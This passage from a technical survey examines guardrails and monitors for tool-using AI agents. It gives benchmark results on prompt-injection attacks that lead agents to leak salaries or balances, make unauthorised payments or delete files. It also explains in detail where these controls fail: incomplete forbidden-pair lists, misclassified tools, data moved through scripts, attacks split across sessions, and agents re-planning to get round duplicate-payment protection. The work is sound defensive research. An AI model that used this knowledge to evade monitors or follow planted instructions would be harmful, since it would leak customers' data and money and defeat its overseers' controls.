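LeanGuard's results look much worse for ordinary users on a second benchmark, DTap, which tests agents in several kinds of business, both on ordinary tasks and against planted instructions. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks through the user's own message from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks through other content from 22.3% to 3.8%. But it also reduced the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

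This fall came mostly from the permissions used in the test, rather than from enforcing order. They allowed agents to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything. Sankar and colleagues examined 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard and failed with it. In 810 of them, LeanGuard's first intervention blocked a change that nobody had authorised, such as a booking or a trade. In another 992, it refused to register a patient, a step the medical tasks required. The phone company's ordinary tasks rarely require changes, and success on them stayed at 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

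An allowlist that left out every tool that changes things would have had much the same effect. The large reduction in successful attacks was therefore due in good part to how little the agents could do, and a bank whose agent must be able to pay people can't count on the same protection. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the agent changed nothing through its tools. The harm was in what it wrote, such as a false statement of the company's policy or a wrong bill amount, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

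### Written rules or a second model

AgentSpec, Agent-C and LeanGuard all rely on rules that someone has written. VIGIL does too, and according to Zhou and Zhang it checks both the order of events and the flow of values between the tool calls it observes. The alternative is to have another language model judge each call based on what came before. The company then doesn't have to anticipate every dangerous sequence, but the model can misjudge a call.

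In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TS-Guard to check tool calls while the agent runs. It takes the user's request, the history and the proposed call as input. It outputs a short analysis, followed by three judgements: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected with an attack, and whether the call is safe, doubtful or unsafe. During training, each answer received a reward of 1, minus a third for each wrong judgement.

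On 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, the specially trained judge TS-Guard identified 89.5% of the unsafe calls and classified 91.7% of all calls correctly. This works out to 37 misses among 352 unsafe calls and 64 false alarms among 868 safe ones. On the same steps, OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, missed no unsafe calls but raised 540 false alarms. TS-Guard is clearly better than that, but if its false alarms were independent, an agent that made ten safe calls would still have a 54% chance of at least one.

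A false alarm does less damage if the agent can respond to it. Mou and colleagues send TS-Guard's analysis back to the agent instead of ending the task. They report that this reduced harmful calls by 65% on average, and that agents under attack completed about 10% more of their ordinary tasks.

TS-Guard did little to enforce company policy when Sankar and colleagues ran it on τ²-bench. Forbidden calls took effect in 22 of 1,390 conversations, compared with 28 without a guardrail, a difference that could easily be chance. Half of the 28 forbidden calls that got past TS-Guard broke a rule about earlier events. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard to recognise malicious requests and attacks, not mistakes such as an agent forgetting to identify an honest customer, so this isn't a fair test of its strengths. Still, the result shows that a guardrail that is good at spotting attacks may not be good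 at keeping steps in order.

A judge can cover clauses that nobody has turned into formal rules. Sankar and colleagues had a Qwen model check the conversations under LeanGuard against the full written policy, and it flagged 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed. Of these, 69 involved matters LeanGuard had no rule for, such as when to transfer a customer to a human agent. Another 108 involved matters LeanGuard had decided using its own evidence. The judge was wrong about many of those because it lacked that evidence. For example, it flagged roaming on phone lines that the phone company's records showed were abroad. In a few cases the judge was right to flag the call, because LeanGuard had relied on a faulty confirmation. A separate model had produced these confirmations from the conversation, and one of them left out the customer's limit on the payment.

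A company can use both methods if the judge can't permit a call that the written rules forbid. The judge can still flag a call that the rules allow. At the bank, the rules would cover the early transfer and the altered amount, and the judge could look for problems such as signs that a customer is acting under pressure. If the judge raised false alarms as often as TS-Guard does, the bank would do better to have it refer doubtful calls to an employee than to let it block them.

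## Blocking forbidden combinations and data flows

An agent can do everything in the right order and still send data to the wrong people. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and e-mails the summary to a distribution list. The company meant the salaries for internal use only, but they are now in an outgoing message. The agent had permission for all four calls and skipped no required step, so a monitor that enforces only prerequisites would allow them all. The bank's leak is the same kind of failure, because the agent verified the customer before it checked the account and the balance still went to a stranger.

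To prevent this, a company can forbid the combination of reading and sending, or it can track where each piece of data may go.

### Forbidden pairs and tuples

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a monitor that forbids combinations. The company assigns every tool to one action type, such as *read*, *write* or *send outside*, and lists the pairs of types that may not occur in the same session. The monitor records which types the agent has used. If $E$ is that set, $X$ the list of forbidden pairs and $t$ the type of the proposed call, then

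$$\text{allow } t \iff \{t, u\} \notin X \text{ for every } u \in E$$

If the list contains the pair *read* and *send outside*, the agent can open the salary file or write to the distribution list, but it can't do both. It can't get around the ban by handing part of the job to another agent, because the restrictions and the record pass down with the job.

Forbidding pairs misses leaks that include an intermediate step. In one of Muruaga's test attacks, the agent reads data, writes it somewhere else and then sends it in an internal message. Reading a document and sharing it with colleagues is normal work, so that pair isn't on the list. An extension of the scheme therefore forbids certain sequences of types, called ordered tuples, even if other steps come in between.

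Fong's set-based monitor can't enforce a ban on the sequence *read, write, send* exactly, because its record is the same whether the read or the write came first. A monitor can enforce the ban without storing the full history, by remembering only how much of each forbidden tuple has already occurred.

### What the guarantee assumes

Muruaga proves a theorem called Composition Soundness, which assumes that every outcome the company prohibits, such as salaries leaving the company, requires at least one specific pair of action types. If the list of forbidden pairs includes such a pair for every prohibited outcome, no sequence of calls that the monitor allows can produce any of those outcomes. The proof is that the agent would have to use both action types in a forbidden pair, but when it requested the second, the first would already be on record, so the monitor would refuse.

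The theorem has three premises:

- The list is complete, so it covers every prohibited outcome.
- The monitor admits calls one at a time. Otherwise, two calls could each pass before the other is on record.
- The list stays fixed for the whole session.

The list of bans can still differ between sessions, because the user's declared task can lift a ban before a session starts if it explicitly authorises both types of action. The theorem then holds only for the shorter list. In the salary example, somebody did ask the agent to read those files and e-mail a summary. If the declared task explicitly authorised both, the ban that would have stopped the leak would no longer apply. A declared task can't lift a ban on an ordered tuple.

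Completeness is by far the strongest premise. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes the company has already done the difficult part, which is to think of every harmful outcome, work out which types of action each one needs, and assign every tool to the right type. Muruaga proposes measuring progress by the share of listed outcomes that the restrictions cover. A company that overlooks an outcome can still score 100%, and Muruaga acknowledges that the measure doesn't account for harmful sequences outside the list.

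The lists can be short. For the 13 banking tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, Muruaga needed five pairs and three tuples. But a single omission can let many attacks through. On InjecAgent, another such benchmark, the full list stopped every attempt to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was removed.

Giving a tool the wrong type has the same effect as leaving a forbidden pair off the list. On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got past the full list. They used two kinds of data-export tool that were classified as *write*. An existing pair would have blocked the attacks if those tools had been classified as *send outside*.

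The right type for the bank's *execute transfer* isn't obvious. An agent can hide digits of a balance in the cents of a payment, so a cautious bank would file it under *send outside*. But the ban on reading and sending would then stop every transfer that follows an account check, including the one in the correct trace. If the bank files it under a separate type for payments, transfers go through, but the list no longer covers this leak. The bank can satisfy the completeness premise only by giving up the agent's main job or by deciding that a few digits in the cents don't count as a prohibited outcome.

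### One order or both

A forbidden pair applies whichever action comes first, but banning *send outside* after *read* would be enough to stop the bank's leak, because a message can't reveal a balance the agent hasn't read yet.

The reverse order is dangerous when the action involving an outsider leaves a channel open. Suppose the agent shares a folder with an outsider, then reads the salaries and saves its summary in that folder. A ban on reading and then sharing wouldn't prevent this leak, because the agent shared the folder before it read the salaries. A ban on the pair in either order would block the agent when it tries to read the salaries. The company could instead forbid the tuple *share, read, write*, which would let the agent read salaries after sharing a folder, as long as it writes nothing afterwards.

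It therefore makes sense to forbid only one order for actions that finish immediately, such as sending an e-mail, but both orders for actions with continuing effects, such as sharing a folder or setting up automatic forwarding.

### Tests of the pair ban

Muruaga's monitor makes five other kinds of check besides the one on combinations. For instance, it requires approval for actions with a high impact and refuses actions that don't fit the declared task. These are the main results:

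| Attack | Success without the monitor | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money to the attacker | 75–100% in most tests | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Muruaga tested the monitor on InjecAgent without running a model. The benchmark supplies a session up to the attacker's tool call, and Muruaga checked whether the monitor would refuse that call. The 100% in the table therefore follows from the test's design, and the 0% means that the eight forbidden pairs of calls, which were chosen for this benchmark, cover all of its thefts. Direct harm usually takes a single call, so there is usually no pair to forbid.

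The AgentDojo test used a live agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test program itself inserted the attacker's call. This is a good way to test a guardrail because the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. As Muruaga points out, the test doesn't cover attackers who spread their calls over many turns or adapt to refusals. Eighteen of 609 attacks succeeded. In 14, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, usually creating a calendar event. In the other four, the agent deleted a file because the list of forbidden combinations didn't include the pair *read* and *delete*.

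In Muruaga's test of 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the monitor substantially reduced the share of user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed. The share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the monitor refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person granted the approvals. On the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. These losses come from all the checks together, so the pair ban alone probably causes a smaller loss.

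Muruaga also compared the pair ban with a simplified imitation of SEAgent, a system that tracks information through a graph of the interactions between agents and tools. The imitation records only the most sensitive data a session has touched and then blocks anything from being sent outside. It let through 1.7% of InjecAgent's data thefts, while the pair ban let through none. SEAgent's developers report 0% for the real system, so the two approaches are about equally good at preventing data theft. On Agent Security Bench, the pair ban stopped every disruptive attack, but the imitation let through 60%, presumably because an agent can destroy data without sending it anywhere.

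### Following the data

A ban based on action types treats all files alike, so an agent loses outside e-mail whether it has read the canteen menu or the salaries. Jiang and colleagues' ChainCaps system attaches the restriction to the data instead. Every value carries a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still be sent to. A destination can be as narrow as one folder or the URLs under one part of a website.

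The company gives each source a starting budget. When tool $t$ combines the values $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into a new value $y$, ChainCaps computes

$$B(y) = \text{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k)$$

where $\text{Pass}(t)$ is the largest budget that the company allows for the tool's output. A call that sends something out goes through only if the destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to it. For the executives' summary, suppose the company allows salaries only on the user's screen:

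| Step | Destinations the result may still reach |
|---|---|
| Read the salaries | Screen |
| Fetch the benchmarks | Screen, web, e-mail |
| Summarise both | Screen |
| E-mail the summary | Blocked, because e-mail is not in the summary's budget |
| Show the summary to the user | Allowed |

Public benchmarks can't restore the permission that the salaries lack, however many tools the agent uses to mix and reformat them. Jiang and colleagues state this as a non-amplification theorem. Let $O(a)$ be the set of sources that contributed to the arguments $a$ of a call, $\text{Init}(o)$ the starting budget of source $o$, and $\text{Req}(t, a)$ the destination the call needs. If ChainCaps allows the call without a special exception, then

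$$\text{Req}(t, a) \in \text{Init}(o) \text{ for every } o \in O(a)$$

The proof follows from the rule for combining values. Budgets change only by intersection, and an intersection never contains a destination that one of the intersected budgets lacks.

Unlike Composition Soundness, this theorem doesn't require anyone to foresee dangerous combinations. If the agent finds a route through five tools that nobody thought of, the salary data still can't get out. This holds only if the company sets a correct starting budget for each source and describes each tool correctly, and if the data moves where ChainCaps can track it. The theorem also excludes covert channels, such as the timing of calls, so its guarantee is weaker than noninterference.

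No monitor can detect which parts of the context a model used, so ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole context and intersects it with the budget of every value the model reads. Once the salaries are in the context, everything the model writes may go only to the screen. A rule about data flow can also impose an order without stating one. If the company counts web requests as sending data out, the agent must fetch the benchmarks before it opens the salary file, because it can't send the request afterwards.

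### Results and the quality of tool descriptions

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 with an attack and 26 without, and ran each task three times per model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with it | Legitimate tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
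| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The remaining attacks mostly moved data in ways ChainCaps couldn't track. For example, an agent could write a script and run it later, or pass data from one shell command to another. These are failures of complete mediation, not of the budget rule. The tasks concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks would work in ordinary use.

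These results also depend on careful descriptions of the tools. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues varied who wrote them:

| Tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| By an expert | 100% | 100% |
| With a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages match 11, 10 and 3 blocked attacks out of 11, so the test may have been small, but the difference is too large to ignore. Naive descriptions let most attacks through and halved the useful work, so a company can't assume that a careless policy will err on the side of safety. The checklist results are encouraging because few companies will have an expert for every tool.

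### Recipients, origins and quotas

A permitted destination isn't always the intended one. *Agenra* uses the example of an agent that has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, once. Agenra labels each value with a sensitivity level, a set of categories and a mark for whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines values, the result gets the highest sensitivity, all the categories, and the mark of trust only if every input had it. If input $i$ has sensitivity $s_i$, categories $C_i$ and trust mark $t_i$, the result has

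$$s = \max_i s_i, \qquad C = \bigcup_i C_i, \qquad t = \bigwedge_i t_i$$

The label stops the agent from sending the full report, but it would still let the agent send other public text, write to a different recipient or send a second copy. Agenra has a separate rule for each of these. The message body must come from the tool that removes the confidential fields, the address must come from a designated directory, and the agent may attempt the call only once. A failed attempt counts, because the mail server may have delivered the message before the error.

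The rule about origin checks only which tool produced the text, so an attacker can still have the agent run a planted document through the same tool and send the output to Alice. The developers prevented this with another rule, which requires the tool's input to be the report.

When permissions have quotas, widening one can block a legitimate sequence of actions. *Agenra* describes a task in which the agent may delete files A and B once each. The guardrail tries the permissions in order, first one deletion of B and then one of A. Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and has only the permission to delete A left. It can now delete A twice, which was forbidden before, but it can no longer delete A and then B, which was legitimate. Agenra therefore includes a check on policy changes. Of 51 changes that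 its developers wrote, 21 preserved every legitimate workflow, and the check certified exactly those 21.

### Rules about what influenced a call

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write their rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. Their monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Their main example forbids an external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data:

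$$\text{deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{external}(a) \land \text{tainted}(a) \land \text{secret}(a)$$

$$\text{tainted}(e) \leftarrow \text{depends}(e, e') \land \text{tainted}(e')$$

An event is also tainted if it is itself untrusted input, and *secret* spreads through the graph in the same way.

This rule would block the e-mail with the salaries if the company treats the web benchmarks as untrusted. If the agent had not read the web page, its input would not be tainted and it could send the salaries. The rule therefore protects against planted instructions but not against an agent that makes the same mistake on its own. A company that worries about both can drop the condition on tainted input, but the rule will then block more messages.

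The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads the salaries and another, which has received nothing from the first, writes to a customer. FORGE allows the message because it doesn't depend on the salaries, whereas a ban on doing both in one session would block it. The graph helps less with a single agent, because FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on its entire history.

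FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts in the graph are correct. A missing link in the graph can hide a leak, while an unnecessary link only causes more blocking.

### Data that outlasts the permission to read it

Taking the account tool away after the agent has checked the balance would not make it safe for the bank to allow messages again, because the balance would still be in the model's context.

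*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes temporary permissions, each of which can carry any of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The session keeps the properties of every permission the agent has held, even after the permission expires, and may never have all three. The session ends only when the agent's context is discarded, so the agent can't clear these properties by asking for a new session.

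In their worked example, a coding agent reads public problem reports, one of which contains a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories. When it tries to publish to a public repository, the guardrail blocks the attempt because the session already combines untrusted input with sensitive data. The agent then uses up a budget that limits its extra permissions and loses access to all eight repositories. Fifteen minutes later it tries to publish again, and the guardrail blocks this attempt too because the session still counts as having sensitive data. A guardrail that checked only current permissions would have allowed the second attempt.

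Parkinson and colleagues present a proposal with an illustrative simulation, so nobody yet knows how much useful work such a rule would prevent. The rule is stricter than ChainCaps in that holding a permission marks the session even if the agent never uses it.

In practice, all these systems are affected by where a session ends. Muruaga tested an attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another, and the monitor did not block it, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Jiang and colleagues report that resetting the context's budget between tasks in ChainCaps cut false alarms on difficult legitimate tasks from 45% to 20%. But a reset is safe only if the program also clears the model's context and any notes the agent has saved.

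### Why legitimate work gets blocked

The false alarms all occur because a cautious monitor treats everything a model does after reading sensitive or untrusted text as influenced by that text. It therefore blocks even the harmless note to the landlord.

Palumbo and colleagues measured how much this caution costs. They ran AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, and then added other defences to it:

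| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Allowlist that a model chooses for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Policy from Fides | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Fides is a Microsoft system for controlling information flow in agents. Its policy blocks any consequential action once untrusted text is in the context, which made the agent fail more than half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. The provenance policy instead checks for each action whether the user asked for that effect and whether the recipient or target comes from an acceptable source. An agent that has read a stranger's e-mail can still pay a bill if the user requested the payment. This policy nearly doubled the number of completed tasks at almost the same level of security.

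The allowlist does surprisingly well in this comparison, preventing most of the attacks that had succeeded while lowering utility by only ten points. It offers no guarantee, because a model picks the tools, but a company that can tolerate an occasional successful attack may reasonably prefer it.

Consulting the history doesn't have to reduce useful work. In the same paper, when FORGE enforced τ²-bench's written airline and shop policies with three large models, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. These policies mostly concern eligibility, consent and earlier steps. An agent that breaks such a rule can often correct the mistake after a refusal, but it can't undo having read a file.

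### Keeping data out of the context

The 33.2% figure makes Fides look worse than it is, because the standard agent lacks Fides's main remedy. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) designed Fides to hide data from the model that plans the work. If a tool result would restrict what the agent may do next, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and Fides inserts the content when the call runs. The content keeps its label, so the policy still applies to the call that contains it. CaMeL also separates the planning model from untrusted data. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this separation allows more flexible control because the planning model's context stays untainted.

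Hiding data from the planning model works well when the agent's steps don't depend on that data. To forward the latest statement to the customer's accountant, the bank's agent makes the same calls whatever the statement contains. But if the customer asks the agent to pay the rent unless last month's payment bounced, it has to find out whether that payment bounced. Fides can put the question to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An instruction planted in a reference line might cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass new instructions to the planning model.

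A short answer can still do great damage. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may only answer yes or no when asked whether a draft is ready for external release. That single bit determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation. The format limits the source's possible answers, but the company must separately decide whether the source may approve a release.

With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. When Costa and colleagues switched the policies off, hiding the data by itself lowered utility by a moderate 6.3%.

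Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps blocked about three times as many recorded attacks as an imitation of Fides that labeled each value on a simple scale of sensitivity. But in their paper on Fides, Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list a value's permitted readers and combine by intersection, much like ChainCaps' budgets. The comparison therefore shows the weakness of simple scales but is little evidence of how well Fides itself works.

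### Approved exceptions

Some legitimate tasks require the flow that a rule forbids. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code to a public repository. Starting a new session doesn't help, since the agent would have to read the private code again. Either the owner must approve an exception, or a trusted component must produce a cleaned version of the code for a separate session.

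An exception should cover as little as possible. ChainCaps accepts a signed token that works once, for one request and the data behind it. In *Agenra*, approval applies to one exact call. The agent needs a new approval if it edits the summary after Alice's manager has approved it, or if it writes the summary again from scratch, even if the text is identical. Trying to send the summary uses up the approval, even if the attempt fails. An attacker who takes over the agent after an approval can't use that approval to send different text.

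Cleaning the data avoids the need to ask anyone, but the cleaning has to work. Changing a label from confidential to public doesn't remove a salary that the cleaning tool missed. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses probabilities to handle this uncertainty. In its example, an agent redacts a file before an outside supplier receives the result. The system turns the agent's steps into a graph of logical facts, assigns probabilities to the starting facts, and uses the graph to assess whether sensitive information could still reach the supplier. This is better than treating every redacted file as safe because it allows for failed redaction, but the result can be no more reliable than the starting probabilities.

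Human approval has limits too. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Some of those requests were surely fine, but people who approve that often are unlikely to be reading closely. Parkinson and colleagues suggest grouping related requests into a single decision and explaining it using facts the guardrail holds rather than the agent's own account, which planted text may have shaped.

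The bank could show the customer the recipient and exact text of the note to the landlord, and send it only if the customer agrees. The customer knows the balance and can see at once whether the note reveals it. A bank employee who had to approve thousands of such notes a day would be a much weaker check.

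## Building the order into the workflow and the tools

Monitors and labels let an agent request any call at any time and then block the wrong ones. A company can also give the agent fewer chances to make a wrong call. For transfer 17, the bank can write the steps into ordinary code, hide each tool until its turn comes, or make the payment system require proof of approval. The bank also has to decide what happens when a sequence stops halfway, for example because the payment system doesn't respond.

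### Ordinary code runs the steps

The strictest design takes the choice of steps away from the model. The bank writes a program for transfers and calls the model only where it needs language:

```
sum = model("How much does the customer want to pay?", message)
transfer = open_transfer(landlord, sum)
if verify_identity(customer) and check_account(customer, sum):
    if approve_transfer(transfer):
        execute_transfer(transfer)
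        note = model("Write a confirmation", sum, landlord)
        send_message(customer, note)
```

The model never requests a tool, so nothing it writes can move the payment ahead of the approval. The program also enforces the rule that the customer must be told, which a monitor can't do by blocking calls alone. If the computer crashes between the payment and the message, the program has to resume at the right line, so the bank must save the program's progress after each step.

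The code also prevents the leak. It fixes the recipient, and it gives the model that writes the confirmation only the sum and the payee, so the note can't contain the balance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for chatbots whose users may be hostile. In its example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and slips in an instruction to give a large discount. The program turns the request into a database query and removes the customer's text before a model writes the answer.

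The bank still has to trust the model to extract the right amount. If the model reads $400 as $4,000, the program still carries out every step in order, but with $4,000. The customer should therefore confirm the amount or type it into a form.

This design allows only tasks that someone has programmed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a looser version, the action selector, in which the model picks from a list of ready-made actions but never reads their results. They conclude that if an assistant for searching and sorting files worked this way, most of the work would go into designing the actions, and users would lose most of the benefit of a language model. Some developers accept that loss. One participant in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risks in agent products, had replaced an adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow".

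### Offering tools stage by stage

Customers change their minds about sums, so the bank may want the agent to choose some of the steps. A program can keep track of the transfer's stage and offer the model only the tools that are valid there:

| Stage of the transfer | Tools the model can choose |
|---|---|
| Unverified | *verify identity* |
| Verified | *check account*, *change amount*, *approve transfer* |
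| Approved | *check account*, *change amount*, *execute transfer* |
| Paid | *send message* |

The stages are the four states of the monitor for transfer 17, and changing the amount again moves an approved transfer back to verified. Here, though, the model doesn't see a tool until its turn, so it should run into fewer refusals. The same method can enforce limits on count, and it can enforce forbidden successors by withdrawing a tool for the rest of the session.

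A model can still write the name of a tool that has been hidden from its list, so the program has to reject such calls. The program also has to update the stage after every call, not after every response. Otherwise, the model could request *change amount* and *execute transfer* together while the transfer is approved, and both would be on the list. When two transfers are open, the program must also check the stage of the transfer named in the call. If transfer 18 is approved and transfer 17 isn't, the agent can see *execute transfer* and call it for 17.

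When a step fails, the transfer stays at its current stage and the agent can try again. A payment with an unknown outcome needs its own stage, where the only available tool looks up the result in the payment system. The design suits procedures that someone can diagram in advance, but not jobs such as investigating a disputed payment, where nobody knows the stages beforehand.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, filter tools at each step without anyone drawing stages. They sort tools into a low-risk set $T_L$, which only read, and a high-risk set $T_H$, which change something. If $S_k$ is the set of tools the agent proposes at step $k$, it may use

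$$T_k = \begin{cases} S_k & \text{if } S_k \subseteq T_H \\ T_L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent proposes *check account* and *execute transfer* together, AgenTRIM allows only the low-risk account check and postpones the transfer. But if the agent proposes *approve transfer* and *execute transfer* together, both are high-risk and both pass the filter. A second model then judges each high-risk call from a short summary of the task's progress. The order of the bank's steps therefore depends on that model's judgement. A model also writes the summary, partly from the tools' results, so text planted in those results could influence the summary.

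AgenTRIM works well against planted instructions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it reduced successful attacks from 24.3% to 2.3% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71.1% to 77.1%, at about twice the cost. Most of the attacks that still succeeded only asked the agent to visit a website, which counts as low-risk.

Betser and colleagues also tested three policies that each required a safety tool to accompany another tool. Over 1,000 requests, AgenTRIM never ran the other tool without its safety tool. An ordinary agent with the same tools didn't either, but only about 15% of its safety calls were necessary. The test checked whether the safety tool was present, not whether it came first.

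### One tool for the whole sequence

If nobody has to decide anything between approval and payment, the bank can merge the steps into a single tool. The agent calls *pay* with a payee and a sum, and code inside the tool verifies, approves, executes and confirms. The bank then removes the separate tools from the allowlist.

This makes the approval rule simple enough for an allowlist, because any series of complete, approved payments obeys it. The allowlist doesn't stop the agent from calling *pay* twice and sending $800. To prevent that, the tool needs a record of which requests it has already paid.

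The agent can't change the amount while the tool is running because it can't make another call during that time. An employee at a terminal still could, so the tool should pay the sum it submitted for approval instead of looking it up again. The tool can also guarantee its own confirmation, but it can't control leaks through other tools on the agent's list.

Merging steps doesn't work when someone has to make a decision partway through, for example when a customer wants to see the fee before agreeing. It also works badly when approval takes hours, because the tool must return "waiting" and continue later.

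### When a sequence stops halfway

A merged tool can still fail between two of its steps. Suppose it approves transfer 17, sends the payment order and receives no answer. The landlord may or may not have been paid. If the tool tries again, it could pay him twice, but if it gives up, the customer could be left with the wrong information.

Programmers usually solve this with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program repeats a request. If the payment system receives a second order with the same key, it doesn't pay again. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can defeat this protection after a timeout by making a new plan, splitting the request or switching to a different tool. At the bank, it could open transfer 18 for $400, or two transfers of $200, and the payment system would treat them as new. Code should therefore handle retries, and the bank should refuse similar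 transfers to the landlord until it knows what happened to the first.

Recognising a duplicate doesn't necessarily show whether the original went through, so the bank may have to check separately with the payment system. Until it knows, it should count the $400 against the agent's spending limit. Withdrawing the approval at this point blocks a retry but doesn't cancel an order the payment system already has.

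If the payment definitely failed, the bank has to clean up the steps that succeeded. One method is a saga, in which every step comes with a compensating action that reverses it. If the approval reserved $400 of the customer's balance, the program releases the money and cancels the approval. But some actions can't be reliably reversed. The bank can ask the landlord to return a completed payment, but the landlord may refuse. Zhou and Zhang add that compensation can't undo disclosing information to outsiders.

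The bank should therefore put every step that is likely to fail before the payment, and put only steps that are safe to repeat, such as the confirmation, after the payment.

### The tool checks the record itself

The designs so far control the agent, but other programs and employees may also be able to make payments. The bank can cover them all by putting the check inside *execute transfer*, which would start with a database command like this:

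```
UPDATE transfers
SET status = 'executing'
WHERE id = 17 AND status = 'approved'
  AND amount = approved_amount
```

The tool sends the payment if the command changes one row and returns an error if it changes none. The early transfer fails because the status isn't yet "approved", and the transfer with the altered amount fails because $900 doesn't equal the approved $400. The database checks the conditions and changes the status in a single operation, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

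The record also persists between sessions, so an agent can make a payment today that was approved yesterday, but it can't make the same payment twice. If the program crashes after the update, the transfer stays at "executing" and nobody can pay it a second time. An employee or another program then checks the payment system to see whether the money moved.

This design enforces prerequisites and count limits if the agent can't write to the record. It works less well for rules that involve two systems. To stop the agent from emailing outsiders after an account check, the mail server would need a record of account checks, which it normally doesn't have. The design also can't make the agent send a confirmation. It rules out almost no legitimate tasks, since an agent that calls the tool too early only gets an error. But the company must be able to change the tool or put its own code in front of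 it.

### Receipts for earlier steps

Approval and payment may happen in separate systems that share no database. In that case, the approving system can issue a receipt, which the agent carries to the payment system. The receipt contains a message $m$ and a code that only a holder of the secret key $K$ can compute:

$$m = (\text{transfer 17},\ \$400,\ \text{landlord's account},\ \text{expiry date}), \qquad r = (m,\ \text{MAC}_K(m))$$

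MAC stands for message authentication code. The agent doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt, and if it edits one, the code no longer matches. When the agent calls *execute transfer* with $r$, the payment system does the following:

1. It recomputes the code from $m$ and compares the two.
2. It checks that the receipt hasn't expired.
3. It compares the transfer number, the payee and the sum with the payment it is about to make.
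4. It checks that it hasn't already paid transfer 17, and records the payment as started.

An early transfer fails because no receipt exists yet. If the agent changes the amount to $900 after approval, the third check fails because the receipt is for $400. A receipt that confirmed only the approval of transfer 17 would let the $900 through. Zhou and Zhang describe the same mistake with e-mail. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that allows it to send any e-mail. The mail server can validate the credential correctly and still send the summary to Bob.

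The fourth check allows only one payment per transfer, because limiting each receipt to one use would still let the agent pay twice. Suppose the bank approves $400, the agent raises the sum to $900, and the bank approves that too. The agent now has two valid receipts. It could pay the $900, change the amount back to $400 and use the older receipt as well.

The first three checks need no record of earlier calls, because the receipt distinguishes an approved call from an unapproved one. Without a receipt, a memoryless check couldn't enforce the approval rule. The fourth check does need a record, because a copy of a receipt is identical to the original.

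Zhou and Zhang cite two systems that work this way. AIP uses signed credentials to tie an agent's authority to specific calls. SUDP ties a user's approval to a standardised description of the operation, and a separate custodian holds the passwords, checks the approval and carries out the operation itself.

The bank has to trust the approving system and keep the key secret. Someone who steals the receipt can do little with it except pay the landlord the approved $400. The transfer number can serve as the idempotency key, so if the payment times out, presenting the receipt again returns the result of the first attempt.

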